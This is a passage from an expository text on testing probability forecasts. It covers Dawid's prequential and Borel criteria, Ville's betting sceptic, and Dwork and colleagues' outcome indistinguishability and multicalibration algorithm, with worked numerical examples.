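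Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own beliefs as doctors treat a diagnostic computer program, relying on them while they work and modifying or discarding them when their predictions clearly conflict with what happens. He admitted that a forecaster who does this is incoherent and has no guarantee of better forecasts afterwards.

The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, accepted the theorem but was not troubled by it, because he thought nobody should expect coherence to make beliefs fit the world. The theorem also assumes that forecasters can say in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, which no one can do. Kadane also asked what finite record should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since no finite record settles what happens in the long run. This is Popper's difficulty again, and Dawid gave an answer close to Cournot's,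 that if the tester chose an event in advance and the forecaster's beliefs gave it a probability near zero, its occurrence must cast doubt on those beliefs.

### Judging only the forecasts made and the outcomes seen

Under Dawid's prequential principle, a test should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. Suppose two weather services gave identical forecasts all year, but their August forecasts would have differed from each other if July had been wet instead of dry. The principle requires any test to give the two services the same result.

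Dawid and Vovk give an example of a criterion that breaks the principle. A tester could compare each day's weather with the probability of rain that the forecaster's model gave for that day before the year began. Two models can give the same day-ahead forecasts all year but different initial probabilities, because the initial probabilities also depend on what each model would have forecast after weather that never occurred. The criterion might therefore pass one forecaster and fail the other on the same record.

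Many forecasters could not supply the extra information. A meteorologist who combines computer output with experience has no complete model and cannot say what they would have forecast after a different July. The test with 100 events follows the principle because it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. An evaluator who follows the principle treats a doctor and a computer program alike, but cannot give credit for sound reasoning or penalize a forecaster who passes without knowing the subject.

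### Borel criteria

Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, combined de Finetti's view that "Probability does not exist" with Popper's view that theories must face observations that could refute them. Popper also held that surviving such tests does not make a theory true, and Dawid adopted this too.

Dawid uses the term Borel criterion for an event, named in advance, to which a theory gives probability 1. If the event does not occur, the theory is refuted. For example, the theory that a coin is fair gives probability 1 to the event that the share of heads approaches 1/2 as the tosses continue without end. The test is the same whether the theory came from a physical law or from somebody's personal beliefs.

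The share of heads is a weak criterion, as von Mises's alternating sequence showed. Dawid adds selection rules like von Mises's, but applies them to forecasts of any kind, not only to repeated trials. He admits only rules that a computer program could follow. If every conceivable rule counted, one of them would happen to pick out only the tosses that landed heads, and no fair coin could pass. Because the infinitely many programs can be put in a numbered list, a correct theory passes all the tests at once with probability 1.

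Borel criteria cannot test an individual probability. For example, the fair-coin theory gives probability 1 to exactly the same events as a theory that gives heads a 90% chance on the first toss and 50% on every later one, so no Borel criterion can refute only one of them. In Dawid's words, observation tests probabilities "in the large rather than individually". He does not regard this as a loss, partly because he proved in 1985 that forecasters who pass all these tests on the same data end up agreeing closely.

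Dawid requires a probability of exactly 1, which avoids Borel's problem of deciding which probabilities are small enough to neglect. But a definitive test then usually needs infinitely many observations, which he calls a potentially serious difficulty. Vovk (2023) says in *Logic of subjective probability* that a similar infinite test is clearly not applicable in practice. Judging a forecaster on a finite record requires a cutoff for negligible probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000, even though the choice of cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

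### Betting against the forecaster

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville turned Cournot's principle into a game. A sceptic buys tickets at the forecaster's own prices, as in de Finetti's bets. At 70%, a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs costs 70p, and one that pays £1 if it does not occur costs 30p. The sceptic starts with £1 of imaginary money, may buy any quantity of either ticket, and must never risk going into debt. Turning the £1 into a large sum counts against the forecasts. The game makes it clear that the critic must choose the test in advance, because nobody can bet on an event after seeing the outcome.

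De Finetti's opponent wanted a guaranteed profit, and could get one only from an incoherent forecaster. Ville's sceptic is willing to lose £1 for the chance to win much more, and so can also expose forecasts that are coherent but wrong. In Devanesan's example, someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow has to sell, for 1p each, tickets that pay £1 if it doesn't. A sceptic who spends £1 on these tickets has £100 the next day. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) distinguishes coherence from "agreement with reality", which a forecaster lacks if an opponent who risks very little makes a substantial gain.

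Large winnings are evidence against the forecasts because they are improbable if the forecasts are right. Every ticket then has a fair price, so the sceptic's expected final sum is £1 however they bet. If the sceptic had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing with £1,000, the expected sum would be more than £1. Ville proved that the chance of ever reaching £1,000 during the game has the same limit. Multiplying the stake by 1,000 therefore counts against the forecasts about as heavily as if an event they gave a 1 in 1,000 chance had happened.

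Suppose the forecaster gives 70% to every event, and the sceptic suspects that only half of them will occur. Before each event, the sceptic keeps 5/7 of the money and spends the other 2/7 on tickets against the event. Starting with £1, the sceptic keeps 71p and spends 29p on tickets that will pay 95p if the event does not occur. The sceptic's money is therefore multiplied by 5/3 when an event does not occur and by 5/7 when it does.

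| Event | Did it occur? | Sceptic's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | £1.67 |
| 2 | Yes | £1.19 |
| 3 | No | £1.98 |
| 4 | No | £3.31 |
| 5 | Yes | £2.36 |
| 6 | No | £3.94 |

Six events provide little evidence. But if 50 of 100 events occur, the sceptic ends with about £6,100, whatever the order of the outcomes. If the forecasts were valid, the chance of the sceptic ever having that much would be at most 1 in 6,100. This is weaker evidence than the 1 in 45,000 from counting the same events, but the sceptic may check the results after every event and stop at any time, which would invalidate the simple count. Against a single 70% forecast, the sceptic can end with at most £3.33, by staking everything on the event not occurring, and would lose it all if the event occurred.

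The result also depends on how well the sceptic guessed what was wrong with the forecasts. If 60 of the 100 events had occurred, the same strategy would have produced only £1.28, while a sceptic who had expected 60 would have ended with about £9.60. If 70 had occurred, as forecast, the first sceptic would have been left with less than a penny. A sceptic who cannot decide between two strategies can put 50p into each and end with at least half of what the better one would have produced from the full £1.

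To decide how much money is enough to reject the forecasts, Vovk suggests a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for a related purpose. On this scale, a sum above £10 is strong evidence against the forecaster, and one above £100 is decisive. In a 2026 article on testing by betting, Shafer's answer is "It depends". He finds cautious betting over many rounds by someone with expertise more persuasive than a careless bet that happened to win.

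A sceptic who bets can detect faults that calibration tests miss. Ville showed that a sequence of coin tosses can have half heads in every part picked out by a given list of selection rules, yet never have more tails than heads. With a fair coin, tails would almost certainly take the lead eventually, so a sceptic can win unlimited money on this sequence by betting that they won't. Conversely, Dawid noted in 2004 that forecasts that withstand every betting strategy a computer could follow also pass his calibration tests.

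Betting can discredit forecasts even before anyone knows the outcomes. Vovk's 2024 paper covers forecasts made several steps ahead and revised along the way. Suppose a doctor gives each new patient a 30% chance of surviving five years, and a year later the average forecast for the same patients, counting those who have died as 0%, is 40%. A sceptic who bought tickets at 30p, each paying £1 if the patient survives the five years, can now sell them at an average of 40p. If this happens with one group of patients after another, the sceptic can discredit the doctor's forecasts long before the five years are over.

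### What passing a test is worth

Rejecting forecasts is easier to justify than accepting them. Vovk points out that a tester who rejects forecasts can control the probability of being wrong. Suppose the tester decides to reject the 70% forecasts if 54 or fewer of the 100 events occur. If the forecasts are right, and the forecaster learned each outcome before the next forecast, the tester will reject them about once in 1,900 tests. The tester can calculate this without knowing anything about rain, patients or loans.

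There is no similar limit on the probability of wrongly accepting forecasts, because they can be wrong in so many ways. If the events really have a probability of 65% instead of the forecast 70%, the same test fails the forecaster less than 2% of the time. With 10,000 events, the difference between 65% and 70% would be obvious, at almost 11 standard deviations. But a forecaster who said 70% when the true probability was 69.9% would probably still pass, since the expected totals differ by only ten events and chance alone moves the total by about 46.

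The forecasts can also be wrong in a way that the test doesn't detect. Suppose 50 of the 100 events involve patients and 50 involve loans, and that all the patients survive but only 20 of the loans are repaid. The total is 70, exactly as forecast. A tester who had planned to count the two kinds separately would have expected 35 of each and found each count about 4.6 standard deviations from that.

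Dawid uses "valid" to mean only that a stated set of tests has not refuted the forecasts. In this sense, the forecasts in the last example are valid relative to a test of the total but not relative to one that separates patients from loans. Dawid takes the same view of scientific theories in general. He thinks every theory may eventually fail, and that people can only hope to find their current theories useful in the meantime.

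Such forecasts may still deserve some trust. Under Shafer's 2026 version of Cournot's principle, people may predict that a forecaster who has consistently withstood certain betting strategies will withstand similar ones in future. He describes this as a type of induction, which assumes that the future will be like the past. Vovk has more confidence in published rules than in individual experts, whose performance can drop suddenly. One of his examples is the genetic rule that the son of a woman who carries the gene for red-green colour blindness has a 50% chance of being affected. Each birth happens only once, but sceptics can bet on many births in different families. Vovk thinks that when a clearly described rule has survived serious attempts to refute it this way, its probabilities come close to being objective.

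## Outcome indistinguishability: the definition and the four levels of access

The critics described so far test whether the real outcomes would be too improbable if the forecasts were right. Dwork and colleagues instead have critics try to tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecasts.

### An idea from cryptography

Programs that need random bits (zeros and ones) often use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random sequence into a much longer one by fixed rules. A generator that turns 100 random bits into 1,000 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so its output is far from truly random, but checking whether a given sequence is one of them may take more computing time than anyone has. Cryptographers compare two sources with a distinguisher, a procedure that receives a sequence from one of them and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference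 between how often it outputs 1 on sequences from one source and on sequences from the other. Under the usual definition, given for example in the University of Toronto's *Lecture 4*, two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, explains that any efficient program can use a generator's output in place of coin tosses if that output is computationally indistinguishable from truly random bits.

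### The definition

Dwork and colleagues treat a predictor as a machine that produces simulated outcomes. One picks a patient at random from the population, draws an outcome from the patient's forecast, and repeats this many times. One then compares the resulting pile of patient files and simulated outcomes with a pile of files and real outcomes. Both piles contain patients from the same population, so they can differ only in how the outcomes relate to the files. In comments on their paper, Goldreich describes its basic notion as ordinary computational indistinguishability, restricted to pairs of items whose first parts (here, the files) come from the same source.

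For the formal definition, one first chooses a class of distinguishers, written 𝒜 ("script A"), and a tolerance, written ε ("epsilon"). The predictor p̃ satisfies outcome indistinguishability, or OI, if for every distinguisher A in 𝒜:

> |Pr[A(i, o*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p̃) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here i is a randomly chosen individual, represented by their record. The symbol o* ("o-star") is that individual's real outcome, and õ ("o-tilde") is an outcome simulated with the forecast. A(i, o*; p̃) is the distinguisher's output, 0 or 1, when it receives the record and the real outcome. The p̃ after the semicolon stands for whatever information about the predictor the distinguisher may use. Pr[… = 1] is the probability that the output is 1, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. The formula means that the probability of A outputting 1 differs by at most epsilon between real and simulated cases.

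This difference is the distinguishing advantage. The definition requires it to be small for every distinguisher in the class, so a single distinguisher with a large advantage refutes the predictor.

A critic can check the definition without knowing Nature's probability p*, even though p* determines how often the real outcomes are 1. The critic can estimate the first probability by running the distinguisher on past cases with their real outcomes, and the second by running it on the same files with simulated outcomes. Both estimates come from a sample, so small gaps between them can arise by chance.

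The original paper deals only with outcomes that either happen or do not. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other kinds of outcome.

### Four groups of patients

Suppose outcome 1 means that a patient develops a certain illness within five years. The files record only age (young or old) and clinic (A or B), which divide the patients into four groups of equal size. The predictor forecasts 0.5 for everyone.

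| Group | True rate | Forecast | Share of all patients who are in the group and have outcome 1 (real) | The same share (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, clinic A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Young, clinic B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Old, clinic A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Old, clinic B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 if the patient is old and the outcome is 1, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 on 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 of real cases and 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.10. If the tolerance is 0.05, this refutes the predictor. With 1,000 cases of each kind, chance typically moves the estimated advantage by only about 0.02, so a critic would almost certainly detect the difference.

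Other distinguishers do worse. One that uses only the outcome, and outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, has no advantage, because half of all outcomes are 1 in both piles. One that outputs 1 only for clinic B patients with outcome 1 has an advantage of 0.05. The best possible distinguisher outputs 1 for old patients who fall ill and young patients who do not. It outputs 1 on 70% of real cases and 50% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.20. This equals the average distance between the forecasts and the true rates, which differ by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the four groups. No distinguisher can have an advantage larger than this average distance.

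If a distinguisher checks whether a person belongs to a group and has outcome 1, its advantage is the group's share of the population times the error in the group's average forecast. Old patients are half the population and their average forecast is 0.2 too low, so the advantage is 0.10. The tolerance matters for small groups because even a large error in their forecasts gives a small advantage. If a group is 1% of the population and its forecasts are 0.5 too low, the advantage is only 0.005.

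A predictor can be wrong for everyone even when no distinguisher in a class has any advantage. Suppose it gives forecasts of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to the four groups in the order of the table. The average forecast is right for the young (0.3), the old (0.7), clinic A (0.4) and clinic B (0.6). If the class contains only distinguishers that use age or clinic, but not both, none has any advantage, even though every forecast is off by 0.1. A distinguisher that checks for old patients of clinic B with outcome 1 has an advantage of 0.025, and one that combines all four groups can reach 0.10.

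Dwork and colleagues point out that if the class contained a distinguisher like these for every possible set of individuals, only predictors close to p* would pass. But there are far too many such sets to check. Even 33 yes-or-no items allow billions of different files, so the number of possible sets is 2 raised to a power in the billions. The only way to describe most of these sets is to list their members. Dwork and colleagues are therefore interested in classes of distinguishers that a computer can run in a reasonable time.

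### The medical board's audit

What a distinguisher can find out also depends on the information it receives. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under some treatment. The board receives historical patient files with either actual outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's forecasts, and the program passes if the board cannot tell the two apart. They define four levels of OI, which differ in what the board may learn about the program.

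| Level | What the board may use |
|---|---|
| No access | The patient's file and an outcome, real or simulated |
| Sample access | Also the program's forecast for that patient |
| Oracle access | Also the program's forecast for any other patient the board asks about |
| Code access | Also the program's full code |

In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions without showing how it arrives at the answers. Rothblum emphasises that the board does not learn p* at any level of access.

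Each level is at least as demanding as the one above it in the table, since a board can ignore the extra information. With oracle access it can ask for the forecast for the patient it is considering, and with the code it can run the program itself. But running a longer program takes more computing power, so at the code-access level Dwork and colleagues let the class of distinguishers grow with the length of the code.

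### Why it matters to see the forecasts

Suppose every patient's true probability of survival is 0.5, and the program forecasts 0.8 for a randomly chosen half of the patients and 0.2 for the other half. Patients who are alike in every relevant way then receive very different forecasts purely by chance.

Without access to the forecasts, the board will have trouble noticing the problem. In almost any large group it can pick out from the files, such as women over 60, about half the patients have a forecast of 0.8 and half have 0.2, so the average forecast is close to the real survival rate of 0.5. To detect the problem, the board would need a long list of which patients are in which half, because the program chose them at random.

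If the board can see each patient's forecast, it can output 1 whenever the forecast is 0.8 and the patient survived. Half the patients have a forecast of 0.8. Half of those patients actually survive, so the board outputs 1 on 25% of real cases. In the simulation, 80% of those patients survive, so it outputs 1 on 40% of simulated cases. The advantage is 0.15.

Dwork and colleagues use a more extreme version, in which the true rates are again 0.5 and the predictor assigns forecasts of 0 and 1 at random. This predictor is multi-accurate for any collection of groups of limited complexity, meaning that its average forecast in each group is close to the average outcome. The distinguisher that checks whether the forecast and outcome are both 1 would have an advantage of 0.25 against it.

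The board uses a calibration check here. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution whether the outcomes are real or simulated. Simulated outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply, so the two distributions can match only if the real outcomes do too.

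A board that received only forecasts and outcomes, with no files, would therefore pass any calibrated predictor, including the one that gave 0.5 to all four groups of patients, since half of the patients fall ill. The board needs the files to refute that predictor and the forecasts to refute the one that assigned 0.8 and 0.2 at random. Sample access supplies both, and Dwork and colleagues prove that OI at this level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means calibration within every group of a stated collection.

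### What queries and code add

Suppose the patients come in pairs of siblings, and in each pair either both survive or neither does. The program forecasts the elder siblings perfectly, giving each a 0 or a 1, but gives 0.5 to every younger sibling. Half the pairs survive. Each file names the patient's sibling, but the board cannot work out for itself who will survive.

With sample access, the board sees a younger sibling's file, an outcome and a forecast of 0.5, and the outcome looks like a coin toss whether it is real or simulated. With oracle access, the board can also ask for the program's forecast for the elder sibling, and output 1 if the patient is a younger sibling whose outcome matches that forecast. Real outcomes always match and simulated ones match half the time. Since half the patients are younger siblings, the board outputs 1 on 0.50 of real cases and 0.25 of simulated ones,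 an advantage of 0.25. Dwork and colleagues argue that oracle access is strictly stronger than sample access by the same method of using the program's forecasts for one group to detect its poor forecasts for another, with harder calculations in place of siblings.

The board in this example chose its question after reading the patient's file. Dwork and colleagues prove that this order is essential. Suppose an auditor may question the program for as long as they like, but must record their findings in a note of fixed length and give up access before receiving any cases. If the note is ten bits long, there are 1,024 possible notes. We can add to the sample-access class a version of the auditor's procedure for each one. A predictor that passes all 1,024 versions also passes the auditor, whatever the note contains. Questions asked in advance therefore give no advantage over a somewhat larger class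 of sample-access distinguishers.

A board can learn things from a program's code that it could not learn from queries. Suppose a program calculates an accurate forecast for each patient, then replaces it with 0.5 in its last step. Every query returns 0.5, but a board with the code can run the program without its last step and compare the discarded forecasts with the outcomes. This example is artificial, but commercial risk scores often reduce detailed calculations to a few broad categories.

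### Several cases at once

Critics usually have more than one case, and the definition extends to distinguishers that receive a batch of cases, either all real or all simulated. A batch can reveal errors that are hard to detect from a single case. For example, if the forecast is 70% and the true rate is 65%, no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.05 on one case, but the error is easy to detect by counting 10,000 outcomes.

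Dwork and colleagues prove that the advantage on a batch is at most the number of cases times the largest advantage on a single case, provided that the distinguishers can query the predictor and have some past cases to draw on. Suppose we replace the real outcomes in a batch of 100 cases with simulated ones, one case at a time. If a distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.4 on the fully real batch and 0.6 on the fully simulated batch, each replacement raises that probability by 0.002 on average. A distinguisher that receives only one case can therefore gain an advantage of 0.002 by putting that case at a random position in the batch and filling the other 99 places with real and simulated cases.

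The result can be used to set the single-case tolerance for a given batch size. A predictor that passes with a tolerance of 0.001 on single cases also passes with a tolerance of 0.1 on batches of 100. For batches of 10,000, a single-case tolerance of 0.001 gives no guarantee, because the bound on the advantage is then 10 and an advantage cannot exceed 1.

### Distinguishers are not tests

A test is usually something one wants to pass. For example, a forecaster whose probabilities are right will almost certainly withstand Ville's sceptic, whatever the weather is like. A distinguisher's output of 1, however, is neither a pass nor a fail, and all that matters is whether it is equally common in the real and the simulated cases.

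Dwork and colleagues illustrate the difference with a distinguisher that compares two groups of people, S and T. From a large batch of cases, it estimates the share with outcome 1 in each group. It then outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference between the shares, and 1 otherwise. If 90% of S and 20% of T have outcome 1, it outputs 1 only 30% of the time. If the shares are equal, it almost always outputs 1. How often it outputs 1 depends on Nature, so it would make a poor test, because a forecaster who correctly predicted that the groups were very different would usually fail.

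It still works well as a distinguisher. Forecasting 0.5 for all four groups of patients implies that clinics A and B have equal rates of illness, so in the simulated cases the output is nearly always 1. The real rates are 0.4 and 0.6, so in the real cases the output is 1 only about 80% of the time. The advantage is 0.2, and the forecasts fail because the output is 1 too often in the simulated cases. If the two clinics really had the same rate, forecasts that gave them different rates would fail instead.

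Tests and distinguishers also hold the forecaster to different standards. A test should pass correct forecasts in any possible world, so a forecaster only has to do as well on it as correct forecasts would in the world where they are most likely to fail. Under OI, the forecaster's simulated outcomes have to resemble outcomes in the actual world. Dwork and colleagues complain that writers on indistinguishability often use "test" for both tests and distinguishers. The link with multicalibration is useful partly because it turns a collection of distinguishers at the sample-access level into a collection of calibration tests.

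### Comparing forecasts with p* directly

Dwork and colleagues use the term prediction indistinguishability for a stronger requirement, which compares the forecasts with the true probabilities instead of comparing simulated outcomes with real ones. The distinguisher receives a real patient, the patient's real outcome, and a number that is either Nature's probability p* or the forecast p̃. No distinguisher in the class should be able to distinguish the two cases.

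They show that one simple distinguisher makes this requirement too strong. It outputs 1 with probability equal to the chance the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. If the forecast was a 0.7 chance of survival, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.7 for a patient who survived and 0.3 for a patient who died.

In a world where every patient's fate is settled in advance and nothing in the files feasibly reveals it, p* is always 0 or 1 and always matches the outcome. The distinguisher therefore always outputs 1 when it receives p*, but only half the time when it receives the forecast of 1/2. Its advantage is 0.5, the distance between each forecast and p*, even though 1/2 is the best forecast anyone could feasibly make. In any predetermined world, this distinguisher's advantage equals the average distance between p̃ and p*, so a predictor can pass with a small tolerance only if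 it is nearly right about almost everyone. A cruder distinguisher, which outputs 1 if the number is exactly 0 or 1, would reject even forecasts of 0.99 for everyone who survives and 0.01 for everyone who dies.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version for almost predetermined worlds. If p* is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 on average, a predictor that passes the simple distinguisher with a tolerance of 0.05 must be within 0.09 of p* on average. If outcomes follow no pattern, the forecaster could achieve this accuracy only by seeing nearly everyone's outcome first.

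Nobody could make the comparison anyway, because nobody knows p*. Ordinary measures of accuracy do not solve this problem. Gopalan and Hu note that the average squared error of a set of forecasts is the average squared distance between p̃ and p* plus the variance that comes from chance, and that the data do not show how large each part is. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.25 whether outcomes are coin tosses or predetermined, but the error comes entirely from chance in the first case and entirely from the forecasts in the second.

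The exception is tests that correct forecasts nearly always pass, whatever Nature is like. For these tests, prediction indistinguishability and OI with sample access are essentially the same requirement, and a predictor that satisfies one satisfies the other with three times the tolerance. Real outcomes paired with p* nearly always pass such a test because p* produced them, and simulated outcomes paired with p̃ nearly always pass because p̃ produced them. It therefore makes little difference which pair is the standard for judging real outcomes paired with p̃. Ville's sceptic can test forecasts this way without p*, but cannot demand that they be close to p*.

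### What the criterion assumes about chance

Goldreich describes a game in which Alice tosses a coin and Bob guesses the result before it lands. If Bob has to guess before the toss, he is right half the time. Guessing while the coin is in the air doesn't help, because although its motion already determines the result, he cannot observe that motion accurately enough. Precise instruments don't help either if he has no time to process their readings. If the instruments feed a powerful computer that solves the equations of motion, he may do substantially better. Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to an observer's information and computing resources, and that at the extreme it is irrelevant whether the world is deterministic.

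Dwork and colleagues take this attitude to forecasts. Cryptography uses simple deterministic procedures to imitate random bits, whereas in OI a simple random model can imitate Nature, which may follow very complicated deterministic laws. The definition assumes nothing about whether chance is real, so even in the predetermined world, where forecasts of 1/2 are all far from p*, they pass every efficient distinguisher with a tolerance barely above zero.

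They acknowledge that this result is both encouraging and worrying. A forecaster can find a model that withstands very powerful scrutiny, but it may be "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". They also call any attempt to recover the true model of Nature from observations futile, which is too strong as a general claim. If p* is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the four groups of patients, anyone with 1,000 files from each group can estimate those rates to within about 0.03. The claim is true of worlds like the predetermined one, where the pattern is too complicated for anyone to find.

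New information can refute forecasts that used to pass. Suppose that, in the predetermined world, a new blood test is positive for exactly the patients who will survive. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when a patient tests positive and survives will do so on half the real cases and a quarter of the simulated ones, an advantage of 0.25. Dwork and colleagues propose that the forecaster should then add the blood test to the files, enlarge the class of distinguishers to use it, and keep adjusting the old predictor until it passes again.

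## How to build a forecaster that passes every test in a class

The procedure that adjusts an old predictor until it passes again, as after the new blood test, can also build a predictor from scratch. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for any class of distinguishers and any tolerance above zero, it turns a forecast of 1/2 for everyone into forecasts that satisfy OI. The forecaster needs past cases with their outcomes and a way to search the class for distinguishers that succeed, but doesn't need p* or any theory of how Nature works.

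### The procedure

Algorithm 1 in Dwork and colleagues' paper uses a signed advantage, which is positive if the distinguisher outputs 1 more often on real cases than on simulated ones and negative if it does so less often. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Forecast 1/2 for everyone.
2. Look for a distinguisher in the class whose advantage is larger than ε in either direction. If there is none, stop.
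3. Shift forecasts by half of that advantage, in the direction the distinguisher has exposed. If a forecast falls below 0 or rises above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new forecasts.

To find the direction for a particular patient, the forecaster runs the distinguisher on the patient's file twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0. Suppose its output is 1 only with outcome 1. If its advantage is positive, patients like this one have outcome 1 more often than forecast, so the forecaster raises the forecast. If its output is 1 only with outcome 0, a positive advantage means that the forecasts are too high, and the forecaster lowers this one. If the output is the same both times, the patient's outcome makes no difference to the distinguisher, and the forecast stays as it is. In symbols, with Δ for the advantage, the new forecast is

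> p̃(i) + (Δ/2) × [A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)]

where the bracket is 1, −1 or 0.

### The four groups again

In the four groups of patients, the true rates of illness were 0.2 and 0.4 for the young at clinics A and B, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the old. Suppose the tolerance is 0.06 and the class has four distinguishers, one each for young patients, old patients, clinic A and clinic B. Each outputs 1 when a patient is in its group and falls ill. The procedure allows any distinguisher whose advantage exceeds the tolerance, but suppose the forecaster always picks the one with the largest advantage, and picks the one for old patients first if there is a tie.

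| Correction | Group | Advantage | Forecast for the old | Forecast for the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Old | +0.10 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Young | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Old | +0.075 | 0.5875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Young | −0.075 | 0.5875 | 0.4125 |

Both age distinguishers now have an advantage of about 0.056, and the procedure stops. The forecasts for the old are still 0.11 too low on average, because a tolerance of 0.06 permits an average error of up to 0.12 in a group that makes up half the population. The procedure also leaves the clinics' average forecasts off by 0.1, because the clinic distinguishers' advantage is still only 0.05.

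With a tolerance of 0.04, the forecaster has to keep making corrections, and three of the next six are for a clinic. The forecasts end at about 0.34 and 0.41 for the young at clinics A and B, and 0.59 and 0.66 for the old. As the tolerance shrinks, the forecasts approach the true rates.

The forecasts approached the true rates partly by luck. If the true rates had been 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which have the same averages by age and by clinic, every correction would have been the same, and the forecasts would still have approached 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

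### Why the procedure stops

Correcting the forecasts for one group can make those for another group worse. After the first correction in the table, the average forecast at clinic A rises from 0.5 to 0.525, although the real rate there is 0.4. The clinic A distinguisher then has an advantage of 0.0625, which is above the tolerance. Each correction may therefore create the need for another, so it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end.

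Dwork and colleagues rule this out by showing that every correction reduces the mean squared distance between the forecasts and p* by at least a fixed amount. This distance is the average of (p* − p̃)² over the population.

A distinguisher's advantage comes only from patients whose outcome affects its output. If the output is 1 only with outcome 1, the chance of a 1 is p* on the real case and p̃ on the simulated one, so this patient contributes p* − p̃. If the output is 1 only with outcome 0, the contribution is the reverse, p̃ − p*. Writing δ for the bracket in the formula above, the advantage is therefore

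> Δ = average of (p* − p̃) × δ

The correction adds (Δ/2) × δ to each forecast. Expanding the square shows that the mean squared distance falls by

> Δ × [average of (p* − p̃) × δ] − (Δ²/4) × [average of δ²]

The first average is Δ and the second is at most 1, so the distance falls by at least Δ² − Δ²/4, or 3Δ²/4. Since the forecaster makes a correction only when |Δ| > ε, each correction reduces the distance by more than 3ε²/4. Raising forecasts below 0 to 0 and lowering forecasts above 1 to 1 never increases the distance, because p* lies between 0 and 1.

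A forecast of 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from p*, so the mean squared distance starts at no more than 1/4, and it cannot fall below zero. There are therefore fewer than 1/4 divided by 3ε²/4, or 1/(3ε²), corrections. With a tolerance of 0.06, that is at most 92. In the four-group example, four corrections reduced the distance from 0.05 to about 0.023.

The proof refers to p* throughout, but the procedure uses only the distinguishers' outputs on real and simulated cases. Each correction brings the forecasts closer to p* on average, but nobody can calculate the remaining distance. In the predetermined world without the blood test, the distance starts at 1/4, the largest possible value, and stays there because no distinguisher triggers a correction.

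Once the blood test is available, the distinguisher for patients who test positive and survive has an advantage of 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.06, the forecaster raises the forecast for patients who test positive five times and lowers the forecast for those who test negative five times. The final forecasts are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the distance falls to 0.014.

The proof of the limit on corrections also works if p* is the probability given a richer record that the forecaster does not have yet. A forecaster who keeps adding measurements to the same patients' files and repairing the same predictor will therefore make at most 92 corrections in total, however many measurements they add.

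Shifting by half the advantage is cautious. If the forecaster knew the advantages exactly, shifting by the whole advantage would guarantee a slightly larger reduction, Δ² instead of 3Δ²/4. But the forecaster estimates them from a sample. A half shift in the right direction still reduces the distance if the estimate is less than four times the true advantage, while a whole shift is only guaranteed to do so if the estimate is less than twice the true advantage.

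### How large the forecaster becomes

The finished predictor is the number 1/2 followed by a list of corrections. To forecast the outcome for a new patient, a computer runs each distinguisher in the list with both possible outcomes and adds the resulting shifts to 1/2. At the sample-access level, each distinguisher also needs a forecast as input, so the computer gives it the forecast reached so far.

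If each distinguisher takes at most s elementary logical operations, the predictor takes O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε². This limit does not depend on how complex p* is. If each record has 33 yes-or-no items, a complete description of p* might require a separate entry for each of the billions of possible records, but a forecaster with a tolerance of 0.06 would still need at most 92 corrections to satisfy the class. The same procedure and limit on corrections apply when distinguishers may query the predictor or read its code, but the predictor can then become much larger.

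### Groups instead of distinguishers

Critics often ask whether forecasts are right for a particular group, such as women or the patients of one clinic. Dwork and colleagues prove that the two lower levels of OI amount to requirements of this kind. At the lowest level, where the tests have no access to the forecasts, OI corresponds to multi-accuracy, which requires the average forecast to be right in every group of a stated collection.

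Each group becomes a distinguisher that outputs 1 only for members with outcome 1, as in the four-group example. The same error gives a smaller advantage in a smaller group, so the tolerance has to be small enough for the smallest group. A tolerance of 0.005 keeps the error to at most 0.05 in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population.

A distinguisher defines two groups, the individuals for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 1 and those for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. In the four-group example, the strongest distinguisher outputs 1 for old patients who fall ill and young patients who do not, so its two groups are the old and the young. A distinguisher's advantage is at most the sum of the forecasts' average errors on its two groups, so forecasts with average error at most ε/2 in every such group satisfy OI with tolerance ε. Checking whether someone belongs to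 one of these groups takes a single run of the distinguisher, so membership is no harder to compute than the distinguisher itself.

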